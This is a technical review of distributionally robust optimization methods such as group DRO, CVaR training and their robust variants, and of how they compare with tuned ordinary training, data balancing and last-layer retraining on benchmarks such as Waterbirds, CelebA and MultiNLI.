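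After many steps, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta$ times the sum of its past losses. An earlier algorithm, which Oren and colleagues published in 2019, instead picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found this algorithm unstable in some settings. Noise in the loss estimates can cause this. Suppose two groups both have a true loss of 1.0, and the batch estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The higher of the two estimates then averages about 1.17. A rule that trains only on the group with the highest estimate therefore switches between two equally good groups and, on average, overestimates the loss of the one it picks.

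Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gradual update converges when the loss is convex. Their bound on the error is roughly proportional to the number of groups divided by the square root of the number of steps, so twice as many groups need about four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The bound applies to the average of the parameters over the whole run, and there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

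*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) limits how far the weights can move by penalizing the KL divergence between them and equal weights. As with the tilted loss, each weight is then proportional to an exponential of the loss, here $\exp(L_g/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda=2$, the three groups above would get weights of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.47, the same as after one step of the ordinary algorithm. But these weights would not change unless the losses did, so C's weight would not keep growing to 0.99.

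A developer cannot always find good weights once and leave them fixed. Sagawa and colleagues show that when the loss is convex, some fixed weighting leads to the DRO solution, but finding it means solving the DRO problem first. When the loss is not convex, there may be no such weighting. In their counterexample with two data points, a compromise model has a worst loss of 0.6, but under every fixed weighting, one of two specialised models has a lower weighted loss than the compromise, even though each has a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

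### Training on the worst examples in a batch

CVaR training has no group weights to maintain, so the usual method treats each batch as a small dataset. For the worst 20% and a batch of ten, it computes ten losses, keeps the two highest and adjusts the parameters to reduce their average. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* analyses this method and notes that Kawaguchi and Lu had already proposed essentially the same one without connecting it to CVaR.

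On average, the batches understate the CVaR. Suppose a large dataset has the same mix of losses as the earlier ten-example model, with a tenth of the examples at a loss of 4.0 and a CVaR at 20% of 2.7. With random batches of five, the method keeps only the largest loss in each, and these losses average 2.14. With batches of ten, the losses it keeps average 2.36. The CVaR is the highest average loss that any fifth of the dataset can have, and taking the worst fifth of every batch does not always select that fifth. For example, the method drops two losses of 4.0 from a batch of five that contains three, and keeps a smaller loss from a batch that contains none.

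The paper proves that the shortfall is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ is the batch size and $\alpha n$ is the number of examples kept from each batch. Halving the bound therefore takes a batch four times as large. In the paper's experiments with linear models on digits and on the ImageNet photo collection, the shortfall was negligible with batches as small as ten. The bound therefore looks pessimistic, at least for linear models.

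A small $\alpha$ causes a different problem, because few examples contribute to each update. In a batch of 256, the worst 10% is about 26 examples and the worst 1% is two or three. Below about 0.4%, only the worst example counts, but the model still has to process all 256 to find it. An average over so few examples is noisy, and the number of gradients needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=1\%$, training can need a hundred times as many gradients as ordinary training. The paper also proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case.

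With the dual formula for CVaR, a developer can instead train the threshold along with the model and get unbiased gradients from random batches. This method has a worse guarantee, with computation that grows as $1/\alpha^2$. For the chi-square ball, Namkoong and Duchi reported that the same approach failed to converge in practice. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* also tests removing the bias with batches of random size, occasionally very large. The resulting gradients vary more from step to step, and simple batches with a well-chosen size and learning rate worked better.

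### Weighting examples or drawing more of them

A developer can apply a weight of 0.47 to a group by multiplying the group's average loss by 0.47 or by drawing 47% of the batch from that group. Both methods give the same expected gradient but different amounts of noise. If the group makes up 5% of the data, a random batch of 100 contains about five of its examples, and multiplication makes 47% of the update depend on those five. Drawing 47 examples from the group spreads the same influence over all of them, which cuts the standard error of the group's average gradient by about two thirds.

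Increasing the weight on a group's loss has no effect when the batch contains no examples from that group. In the Waterbirds dataset, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a random batch of 128 contains about 1.5 of them on average, and 22% of batches contain none.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm combines the two approaches. It draws from all groups equally, then multiplies each group's loss by its adaptive weight. A batch of 128 would have 32 waterbirds on land. After 4,795 draws, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land has come up about 21 times, while images in the largest group have come up less than once on average. A large network can memorise images that recur this often, and their training loss is then a poor measure of how well it recognises other waterbirds on land. Balanced batches also contain fewer examples of each group as the number of groups grows.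 With 64 groups, the largest number Sagawa and colleagues tried, a batch of 128 has only two examples from which to estimate each group's loss.

### Compute and tuning

Keeping track of the weights adds little running time. Sagawa and colleagues found that running time differed by less than 5% from ordinary training over the same number of passes through the data. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports similar running times for all its methods in an experiment with a small text classifier, including ordinary training, group DRO, CVaR and a chi-square ball. A variant of group DRO that allows for contamination took 5–7% longer.

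Tuning requires many more training runs, because the developer has to choose $\eta$, or a radius or an $\alpha$, and also revisit settings that ordinary training leaves at their defaults. When a network fits every training example, as the bird classifier did, its losses are all close to zero, so reweighting them has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop their networks from fitting the data perfectly, either by raising the penalty on large parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or by stopping training early. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, stopping early helped but the stronger penalty didn't.

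A further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than their training loss suggests. At $C=2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,600. On Waterbirds, $C=2$ gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings), while $C=4$ helped the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

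A developer needs group labels on the validation data to make such choices. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs these labels for every training and validation example, and that they often don't exist.

### How noise misleads the weights

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, tracked group DRO's weights while training a language model. They distilled three expert models, for mathematics, programming and following instructions, into one student with 3 billion parameters, which learned to imitate them. The student answered each prompt, and the expert for that domain gave its probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one). The loss was the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the expert's. They treated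 each domain as a group and divided its loss by its level early in training, with $\eta$ set to 0.03. Each run had 150 steps of 1,024 prompts.

Over 145 steps, the domain with the highest loss changed 52 times. In 54% of the steps without spikes, the gap between the highest loss and the second highest was less than one standard deviation of the noise. There was little evidence in those steps that the top domain was worse than the next, but the update moved weight anyway. Such errors accumulate like a random walk. They also favour the domain with the noisiest loss, because the noise is multiplicative. For example, an estimate that is equally likely to be double or half the true value averages 1.25 times the true value.

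At one point the loss for programming rose to about 30 times its typical level within a dozen steps. Its weight went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even though programming was no longer the worst domain. This happened because the weights depend on the sum of past losses. If programming has a loss of 30 in one step and the other two domains have a loss of 1, then at $\eta=0.03$ its weight rises from 0.30 to 0.51 in that step. To undo this, the other domains' losses must each exceed that of programming by a total of 29 over later steps, which takes 145 steps if the difference is 0.2 per step. Summing past losses stops the weights from jumping between groups, but it also makes them slow to recover from a temporary spike.

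Weight also went to domains that were hard to imitate rather than to those that were getting worse. The three experts produce divergences on different scales. When Chen and colleagues used the raw values, group DRO eventually put the whole budget into programming and gave almost no weight to instruction following, which had slipped furthest from its own best level. Dividing by the initial level corrects the scale but doesn't show whether a domain has worsened since its best level. A domain whose loss falls from 1 to 0.2 and then doubles to 0.4 still ranks as better off than a domain stuck at 0.9.

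Whether this is a mistake depends on what the losses measure. When four groups of bird photographs are scored in the same way, it makes sense to define the worst group as the one with the highest loss. In distillation, a high loss may only mean that one expert is harder to imitate than another, and extra prompts may not reduce it.

### Three repairs and their results

Chen and colleagues' scheduler changes the number of prompts per domain every ten steps. It starts from an allocation that gives more prompts to domains that have much room to improve and are still improving, then shifts it towards the worst case.

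The scheduler estimates the standard error of the leading domain's progress score and, to avoid reacting to noise, moves the allocation towards equal shares when the score is less than four standard errors. Chen and colleagues replayed the scheduler on recorded losses with and without this rule. When the gap between domains was within one standard deviation of the noise, shares ranged from 0.17 to 0.40 with the rule and from 0.15 to 0.65 without it. When the gap exceeded two standard deviations, the share still rose to 0.57 on average.

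To limit the effect of spikes, the scheduler clips every loss to within a factor of about 1.65 of the median of the previous five, and recalculates the allocation each time instead of multiplying the old one. The largest shift in the allocation after an artificial one-step spike was 0.033, compared with 0.172 without clipping. A lasting jump to a new level still passes through in full from the fourth step. A burst that builds up over a dozen steps would partly get through, but its effect would fade once it ended.

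The scheduler also redefines the worst case as the domain whose loss has risen most above its own lowest level. If a domain's loss is 1.5 times its lowest level, the scheduler multiplies that domain's share by 1.5. The multiplier is capped at 2, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. In the replay, this raised the worst-case domain's average share from 0.28 to 0.38.

The table gives the students' scores in per cent, averaged over three runs. AIME tests competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench (LCB) tests programming, and IFEval and IFBench test instruction following. The progress-based scheduler, D³-MOPD, is an existing method with no worst-case component.

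| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 23.3 | 23.3 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 |
| Progress-based scheduler | 24.8 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 74.2 | 23.4 |
| Plain group DRO | 23.9 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 74.0 | 23.4 |
| Chen and colleagues' scheduler | 26.7 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 23.0 | 74.7 | 23.1 |

Plain group DRO was unstable but still beat the fixed mixture on every test. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the fixed mixture drew about half of them from instruction following and group DRO drew a fifth. Noise was also a problem for the progress-based scheduler. In one run, seven of its 14 updates changed some domain's share by more than 0.3, and Chen and colleagues attribute five of the seven to noise. The instability therefore comes partly from using noisy losses to adjust the mixture, whether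 or not the aim is to protect the worst domain.

The new scheduler beat plain group DRO on five of the six tests, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The largest gains were in mathematics, where each test has only 30 problems. The two methods also differ in more than the three repairs. Plain group DRO multiplied the losses while drawing prompts in fixed proportions, whereas the new scheduler draws more prompts. Chen and colleagues say that multiplying the losses amplified the noise.

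Removing one repair at a time gives a cleaner comparison. The full new scheduler averages 32.9 over the six tests, compared with 32.3 without the noise rule, 32.6 without clipping, and 32.9 without the tilt towards domains that have slipped. The tilt is meant to protect the weakest domain rather than raise the average, but the IFEval score was also higher without it, at 75.7 compared with 74.7. Each variant was run only once, so small differences mean little, but the worst-case tilt is the part of the scheduler with the least evidence that it improves the trained model.

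The scheduling takes 0.04 milliseconds in a training step of about 12 minutes, but the scheduler has thirteen settings, which are slow to tune. A 150-step run takes about 31 hours on 16 graphics processors, so trying five values of one setting would take about 2,500 processor-hours. Chen and colleagues checked the sensitivity to several settings by replaying the scheduler on recorded losses, which takes little computation but can't show how the trained model would differ.

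### Wrong labels and outliers

Noise makes a batch estimate too high in some steps and too low in others, so these errors tend to average out. The effect of a wrong label doesn't, because the example keeps a high loss until the network memorises the wrong answer. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task a tenth of the labels in group A are wrong, at random, and all of group B's are right. A model that doesn't memorise the errors cannot get its average loss on A below about 0.33 (with the usual logarithmic loss), even if it has learned every right answer. As long as B's loss is lower than that, group DRO keeps moving weight to A, even when the model can't improve on A any further without memorising the errors.

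With CVaR, mislabeled examples can make up a much larger share of the selected examples than of the full dataset. If 1% of labels are wrong and a developer trains on the worst 5% of examples, a fifth of those examples can be mislabeled.

One experiment found less harm than this suggests. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes an ensemble, a set of models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, trained with extra weight on high-loss examples. When 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were replaced at random, this ensemble did better than one that gave extra weight to random examples, and better than methods without DRO. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels produce erratic losses, while underrepresented examples have consistently high losses, so the method ends up selecting the latter. This is plausible for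 random mistakes but less so for systematic ones, as when an annotator labels every bird in a forest a landbird, since those could also have consistently high losses.

The simplest defence is to discard the most suspicious examples. In 2021 Zhai and colleagues proposed DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), which drops a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples with the highest losses and takes the worst case over the rest. In the ten-loss example with $\epsilon=10\%$, it drops the loss of 4.0. This helps if the example was mislabelled, but if it was a rare bird, DORO has removed a case that the developer wanted to protect. On Waterbirds, dropping 1.2% of the training images could remove every waterbird on land. The method works only if the developer knows roughly how many examples are bad, and if these have higher losses than the rare, correct ones.

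Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's algorithm has no bound on its error or running time. They model damage to the training data separately from later changes in the distribution. An adversary may replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples with anything, and the clean distribution may then shift within a Wasserstein ball. For linear models with suitable convex losses, the worst case over this ball reduces to a penalised average, which must then be minimised even though some of the data are bad. At each step, their algorithm replaces an ordinary average over the inputs with a robust estimate that stays close to the clean average however extreme the bad points are.

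The trained model's worst-case loss is within order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the best achievable, so reducing the contamination $\epsilon$ from 4% to 1% halves the bound on the gap. The developer has to supply $\epsilon$, and the clean inputs must have limited variance in every direction. The proof covers linear models but not neural networks. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas also show that an earlier method, outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, becomes a form of CVaR as the allowed shift shrinks to zero. In that limit it ignores the examples with the lowest losses and keeps the outliers, which a developer with bad training data needs to exclude.

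Another approach measures the distance between distributions with unbalanced optimal transport, which is related to the Wasserstein distance but lets a distribution gain or lose probability, with a penalty for doing so. Wang and colleagues used it in 2024 and added a second penalty, based on prior knowledge, to reduce the influence of suspect data. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) tests a new way to compute this objective on handwritten digits with 85% noise in the training labels. The new method did better on the worst digit, but the earlier one had higher overall accuracy. Both results are optimistic because the paper reports the best test score across all the settings tested, chosen separately for each measure.

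Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, allow arbitrary label errors within known groups. They study a single artificial neuron, the simplest model with a non-convex loss, and prove that an efficient algorithm can find parameters close to those of the best neuron for the worst case. The squared distance is at most a constant times the best neuron's loss on its worst group, plus a small error. The guarantee is therefore weak when bad labels leave even the best neuron with a high loss on some group. It also assumes that extreme inputs are rare and that the inputs in each group vary in every direction. They also tried their weight update on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, but present this only as an illustration.

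All these methods have to tell bad examples from rare ones without any examples known to be rare. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses a reference set of known rare examples to judge how much each training image should count. For Waterbirds, this set consists of validation images from the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A mislabelled landbird in a forest may have as high a loss as a real waterbird on land, but it need not resemble the waterbirds in the reference set. The method requires someone to find and correctly label enough examples of the rare groups first.

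## Does worst-case training beat ordinary training with simple corrections?

A well-tuned group DRO model usually has far higher worst-group accuracy than a model trained by ERM with standard settings. Most of this gap closes if the developer uses the same group labels to tune ERM or to balance the training data. Group DRO keeps a clear lead on one widely used language dataset, but has little or no lead on most of the others.

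### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences used negation words such as "never" and "nobody" mostly in contradictions, so a model can treat these words as a shortcut. The three labels, each with and without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

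The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet50 on the images and BERT, a pretrained language network, on the sentences. Group DRO used group labels in training, but neither method's models used them to make predictions at test time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Settings | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
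| | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, the networks fit the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO beat ordinary training by 17 points on Waterbirds, less than a point on MultiNLI and nothing on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as no improvement, despite the Waterbirds result. When they stopped the networks from fitting the data perfectly, group DRO led by 12 to 79 points.

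The largest of these leads overstate group DRO's advantage, because the settings that helped it made ERM much worse. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and under ERM those are the rare ones. With early stopping on Waterbirds, the ERM network got only 7.1% of its worst group right, even in training. Sagawa and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, choosing the penalty and stopping point separately for each method by accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy was then 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

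### Why a perfect fit removes most of the advantage

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to reweight, so it is close to optimal for both ERM and group DRO. It can still do badly on new cases, as *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows with a small simulation. The data have a useful feature that separates the two classes almost perfectly, a misleading feature that agrees with the label in 90% of cases, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The misleading feature has larger values than the useful one, so a linear model learns it faster. The model trained with ERM used the misleading feature for the majority and memorised the minority by their noise. This left little training loss for the useful feature to reduce, and the model failed on new minority cases.

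Many models fit such data perfectly, so weighting could still matter by leading training to a better one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that in some settings it doesn't. They study all methods that repeatedly assign weights to the training examples and take a step to reduce the weighted loss, including ERM, fixed weights, CVaR and group DRO.

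A linear model with three parameters, all starting at 0, illustrates their main idea. Suppose one training example has the input (1, 0, 0) and the target 1, and the other has the input (0, 1, 0) and the target −1. Steps on the first example change only the first parameter, steps on the second change only the second, and no step changes the third. Training can therefore fit both examples only at (1, −1, 0). Giving one example a hundred times the weight changes how soon its parameter reaches its final value, but not what that value is. More generally, every step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and exactly one point that training can reach this way fits all the examples.

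Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters under ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO.

The proof for linear models requires squared loss, linearly independent inputs and a training loss that falls to zero. For neural networks, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of a reweighted model and an ERM model become identical as the layers grow infinitely wide. That result also requires a small learning rate, example weights that settle at positive values, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU used in ResNet50. They also have results for classification, and show that a penalty on the parameters makes no difference unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The earlier experiments likewise needed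 unusually strong penalties.

All of this describes the model that training would reach if it continued forever. If a developer stops early, the weights do affect the model. Real networks also don't follow the theorem exactly. On Waterbirds, group DRO led by 17 points even though every training image was classified correctly.

Discarding examples avoids the problem, because the model no longer has to fit them. Without its first example, the three-parameter model ends at (0, −1, 0). Training on new examples also goes beyond reweighting. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, search for the worst case among the distributions a generative model can produce, so the uncertainty set can contain images that are not in the training data. They use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and report better results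 than other methods under distribution shift.

### A worst case that ranks models by their average

Another objection applies to training against the worst case in a divergence ball around the training data, even when the model doesn't fit that data perfectly. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that under zero-one loss, worst-case error over the ball ranks models in the same order as ordinary error, except where it has already reached 100%.

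The reason is that zero-one loss has only two values. The worst distribution moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the resulting error depends only on how many wrong answers there are, not on which groups they come from. Models A and B, from the start of this report, had error rates of 5.35% and 6.45%. Over a chi-square ball of radius 1, their worst-case error rates are 27.9% and 31.0%, so model A still has the lower error, even though it gets half of the minority group wrong. A developer choosing between trained models by this worst case would make the same choice as one using average accuracy.

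The theorem doesn't directly cover training, which uses a smooth loss that is higher for a confident mistake than for a narrow one. Hu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no task, a stationary point of the DRO problem (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which puts more weight on examples the model gets badly wrong. For linear models with a convex loss, these points are true minima. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers but doesn't necessarily make it better at classifying the cases that will become more common. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, both the steeper loss and the ordinary one lead to the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution.

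Hu and colleagues conclude that the ball allows too many kinds of shift, and they add assumptions about how the data can change. Group labels make one such assumption possible. Group DRO ranks model B above model A because its uncertainty set includes only shifts that move weight between whole groups.

### Balancing the groups

If group labels matter most, a developer may be able to use them without a worst-case objective. Idrissi and colleagues tested two simpler methods. Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest and then trains by ERM. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws equally often from each group. They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, in which a model decides whether an online comment is toxic. The groups in CivilComments depend on the label and on whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a gender.

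They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Every method, including ERM, therefore used group labels for validation, but only subsampling, reweighting and group DRO also used them for training. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

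| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as reweighting and slightly less than subsampling at 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods except on MultiNLI. (Balancing only the labels, which requires no group labels in training, averaged 76.2% over the four datasets when done by reweighting.)

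Subsampling works with very little data. On Waterbirds it keeps 56 images from each of four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795, and on CelebA it keeps about 3%. As a result, each pass through the data takes a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Subsampling also needs less tuning. With only the usual mild penalty and no early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points of worst-group accuracy and reweighting lost 12, but subsampling lost only 1.5. We would expect this from the argument about perfect fits, since only subsampling changes which examples the network has to fit.

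MultiNLI provides the best evidence that a worst-case objective can improve on balancing. Sagawa and colleagues found an even wider gap there, with 77.7% for group DRO and 64.8% for reweighting, which was below ERM. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn to compare the sentences anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic a correction for such a mild shortcut. Reweighting always gives the smallest group a sixth of the weight, about 23 times its share of the data, whereas group DRO increases a group's weight only while its loss is high.

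Idrissi and colleagues also blame the amount of data that subsampling discards, but this can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling discards an even larger share of CelebA and still comes within about a point of group DRO there. Perhaps recognising blond hair takes fewer examples than judging whether one sentence implies another.

### The baseline varies more than the method

*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Jeong, Kahng and Kim, tested ERM and group DRO again. Comparing its results with the older ones shows how much they depend on how researchers train ERM. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for ResNet50 networks. The rows for early stopping and separate tuning come from Sagawa and colleagues, those for the strong penalty and SubpopBench from Jeong and colleagues, and the last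 row from Idrissi and colleagues.

| How the researchers set up the comparison | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Strong penalty for both methods | 23.5 | 84.1 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| Separate tuning | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| SubpopBench protocol | 69.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| Best of 50 random settings | 85.5 | 87.1 | 79.7 | 86.9 |

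On CelebA, group DRO's results vary by only about 3 points, while ERM's range from 25.0% to 79.7%. Group DRO's apparent advantage can therefore be anywhere from 7 to 63 points, depending almost entirely on the ERM baseline. When a paper reports that a new method beats ERM by 60 points on Waterbirds, it is useful to check first how the researchers tuned ERM.

ERM's best results came from settings chosen using group labels in the validation data. To measure how much these labels contribute, Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings again by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require them. ERM's mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points, from 73.5% to 57.9%. Group DRO's fell by 14.9 points, to 65.6%, even though it still had group labels for all its training data. That was 7.9 points below the result for ERM with group labels in validation but not in training.

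This matters for a developer with a limited labelling budget, because a validation set is usually much smaller than a training set. In these experiments, labelling the validation set by group improved worst-group accuracy about twice as much as replacing ERM with group DRO. The labels help because worst-group accuracy often peaks early and then declines, and this decline is hard to see in average accuracy. Subsampling was the least affected by the absence of group labels, falling by 10.4 points to 68.4%.

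### Retraining the last layer

Another correction, last-layer retraining, changes only the last layer of an ERM network. A network such as ResNet50 turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. The developer trains the whole network by ERM, then replaces the last layer with a new one trained on equal numbers of examples from each group. These examples can come from the validation set, so the main training set needs no group labels. Training one layer also takes little enough computation to repeat many times.

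Jeong and colleagues test this method, among others, on eight datasets from SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built for *Change is Hard*. MetaShift has cats and dogs in different settings, NICO++ has 60 object categories in six contexts, and Living17 has 17 animal classes. The groups in CheXpert depend on race and gender. All the methods had access to group labels, though ERM doesn't use them in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for ERM, four methods that use the labels, and Jeong and colleagues' own method, MEDRO.

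| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | NICO++ | CheXpert | Living17 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 82.6 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 85.6 | 41.9 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 68.7 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 75.3 | 30.7 | 67.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 23.7 | 71.7 | 29.0 | 66.2 |
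| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 37.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 67.4 |
| MEDRO | 83.8 | 90.4 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 85.9 | 39.1 | 75.0 | 32.6 | 69.5 |

On Waterbirds, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0%, higher than any other method in the comparison. The rest of the network came from ordinary training, so its features must already have been good enough to tell a waterbird from a landbird. ERM's errors came mostly from how the last layer combined information about the bird and the background. For this kind of spurious correlation, a developer may not need to change how the network learns its features.

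Last-layer retraining scored only 23.7% on NICO++, compared with 37.6% for ERM. That one result is why its mean is below group DRO's. NICO++ has 60 categories and six contexts, so a balanced set may contain very few examples of each combination. On MultiNLI, last-layer retraining improved on ERM by less than 2 points, while group DRO improved on it by 9.

Across the eight datasets, the four existing corrections raised ERM's mean by 8.6 to 11.1 points. Reweighting was 1.3 points ahead of group DRO. None of the four helped much on Living17, where the test images have attributes absent from the training data.

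It is not entirely clear how Jeong and colleagues chose the settings. In one passage, they describe a protocol that allows choosing the best model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, which they acknowledge isn't feasible in real use. In another, they describe using validation data to choose. If test accuracy guided the choice for any method, that method's figures are too optimistic.

### A newer form of group DRO

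MEDRO, or multi-expert DRO, gives each group its own last layer, called an expert, while all the groups share the rest of the network. Jeong and colleagues argue that one classifier can be too restrictive when the best decision rule differs from group to group. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the loss when expert $i$ handles data from group $j$. With $m$ groups, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^m R_{i,i}+\gamma\,\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}.$$

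The sum rewards each expert for doing well on its own group. The maximum covers all $m^2$ pairs, so it also penalises an expert that fails on another group's data, and $\gamma$ sets how much this penalty counts. New cases come without group labels, so by default the model averages the experts' scores. A small extra network can instead learn how much weight to give each expert on each input, which Jeong and colleagues call gating.

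MEDRO had the highest mean in the researchers' SubpopBench comparison, at 69.5%, or 70.0% with gating. Without gating, it beat simple reweighting by 0.8 points. LISA, an older method that trains on blends of examples from different groups or classes, reached 69.3%. In a separate test with a strong penalty, MEDRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.4% on CelebA and 86.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.7% and 84.1% for group DRO. However, MEDRO's average accuracy was 1.5 to 1.9 points lower, and the researchers had chosen $\gamma$ using results on these same two datasets.

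To test whether the extra layers alone explain MEDRO's improvement, Jeong and colleagues gave group DRO several last layers and averaged their scores. This raised group DRO's mean on SubpopBench from 67.4% to 67.8%, still 1.7 points below MEDRO. They conclude that most of the gain comes from considering all pairs of experts and groups.

Another possible explanation is that the balanced term in the objective helps. If every expert were the same, the objective would be the sum of the group losses plus $\gamma$ times the highest one, which is a mixture of balanced training and group DRO. The version of group DRO with several layers has no balanced term, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation. Reweighting alone already beats group DRO on these datasets, so this explanation deserves its own experiment, which would need only one last layer.

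The argument for separate experts also has a problem. If each expert is a linear layer, averaging their scores gives the same predictions as a single linear layer with their average parameters. Without gating, the finished model is then no more flexible than the single classifier it replaces, so any benefit must come from how the experts affect the shared features during training.

### When the test data come from somewhere new

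The test data discussed so far contained groups that were also in the training data. Group DRO does worse when the test data come from new sources. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on realistic tasks, *WILDS* and the study that introduced the DomainBed benchmark, in which none of the methods designed for distribution shift did better than ERM in most cases.

The WILDS figures in Jeong and colleagues' paper show the same pattern. In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital not in the training data. Group DRO was 68.4% accurate and ERM 70.8%, though both varied by about 7 points between runs. In iWildCam, which identifies animals in photographs from new camera locations, group DRO scored 23.9 on a scale that counts every species equally, while a pretrained ERM network scored 31.0. In PovertyMap, which estimates wealth from satellite images, the correlation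 between predicted and true wealth in the worst group was 0.39 for group DRO and 0.45 for ERM.

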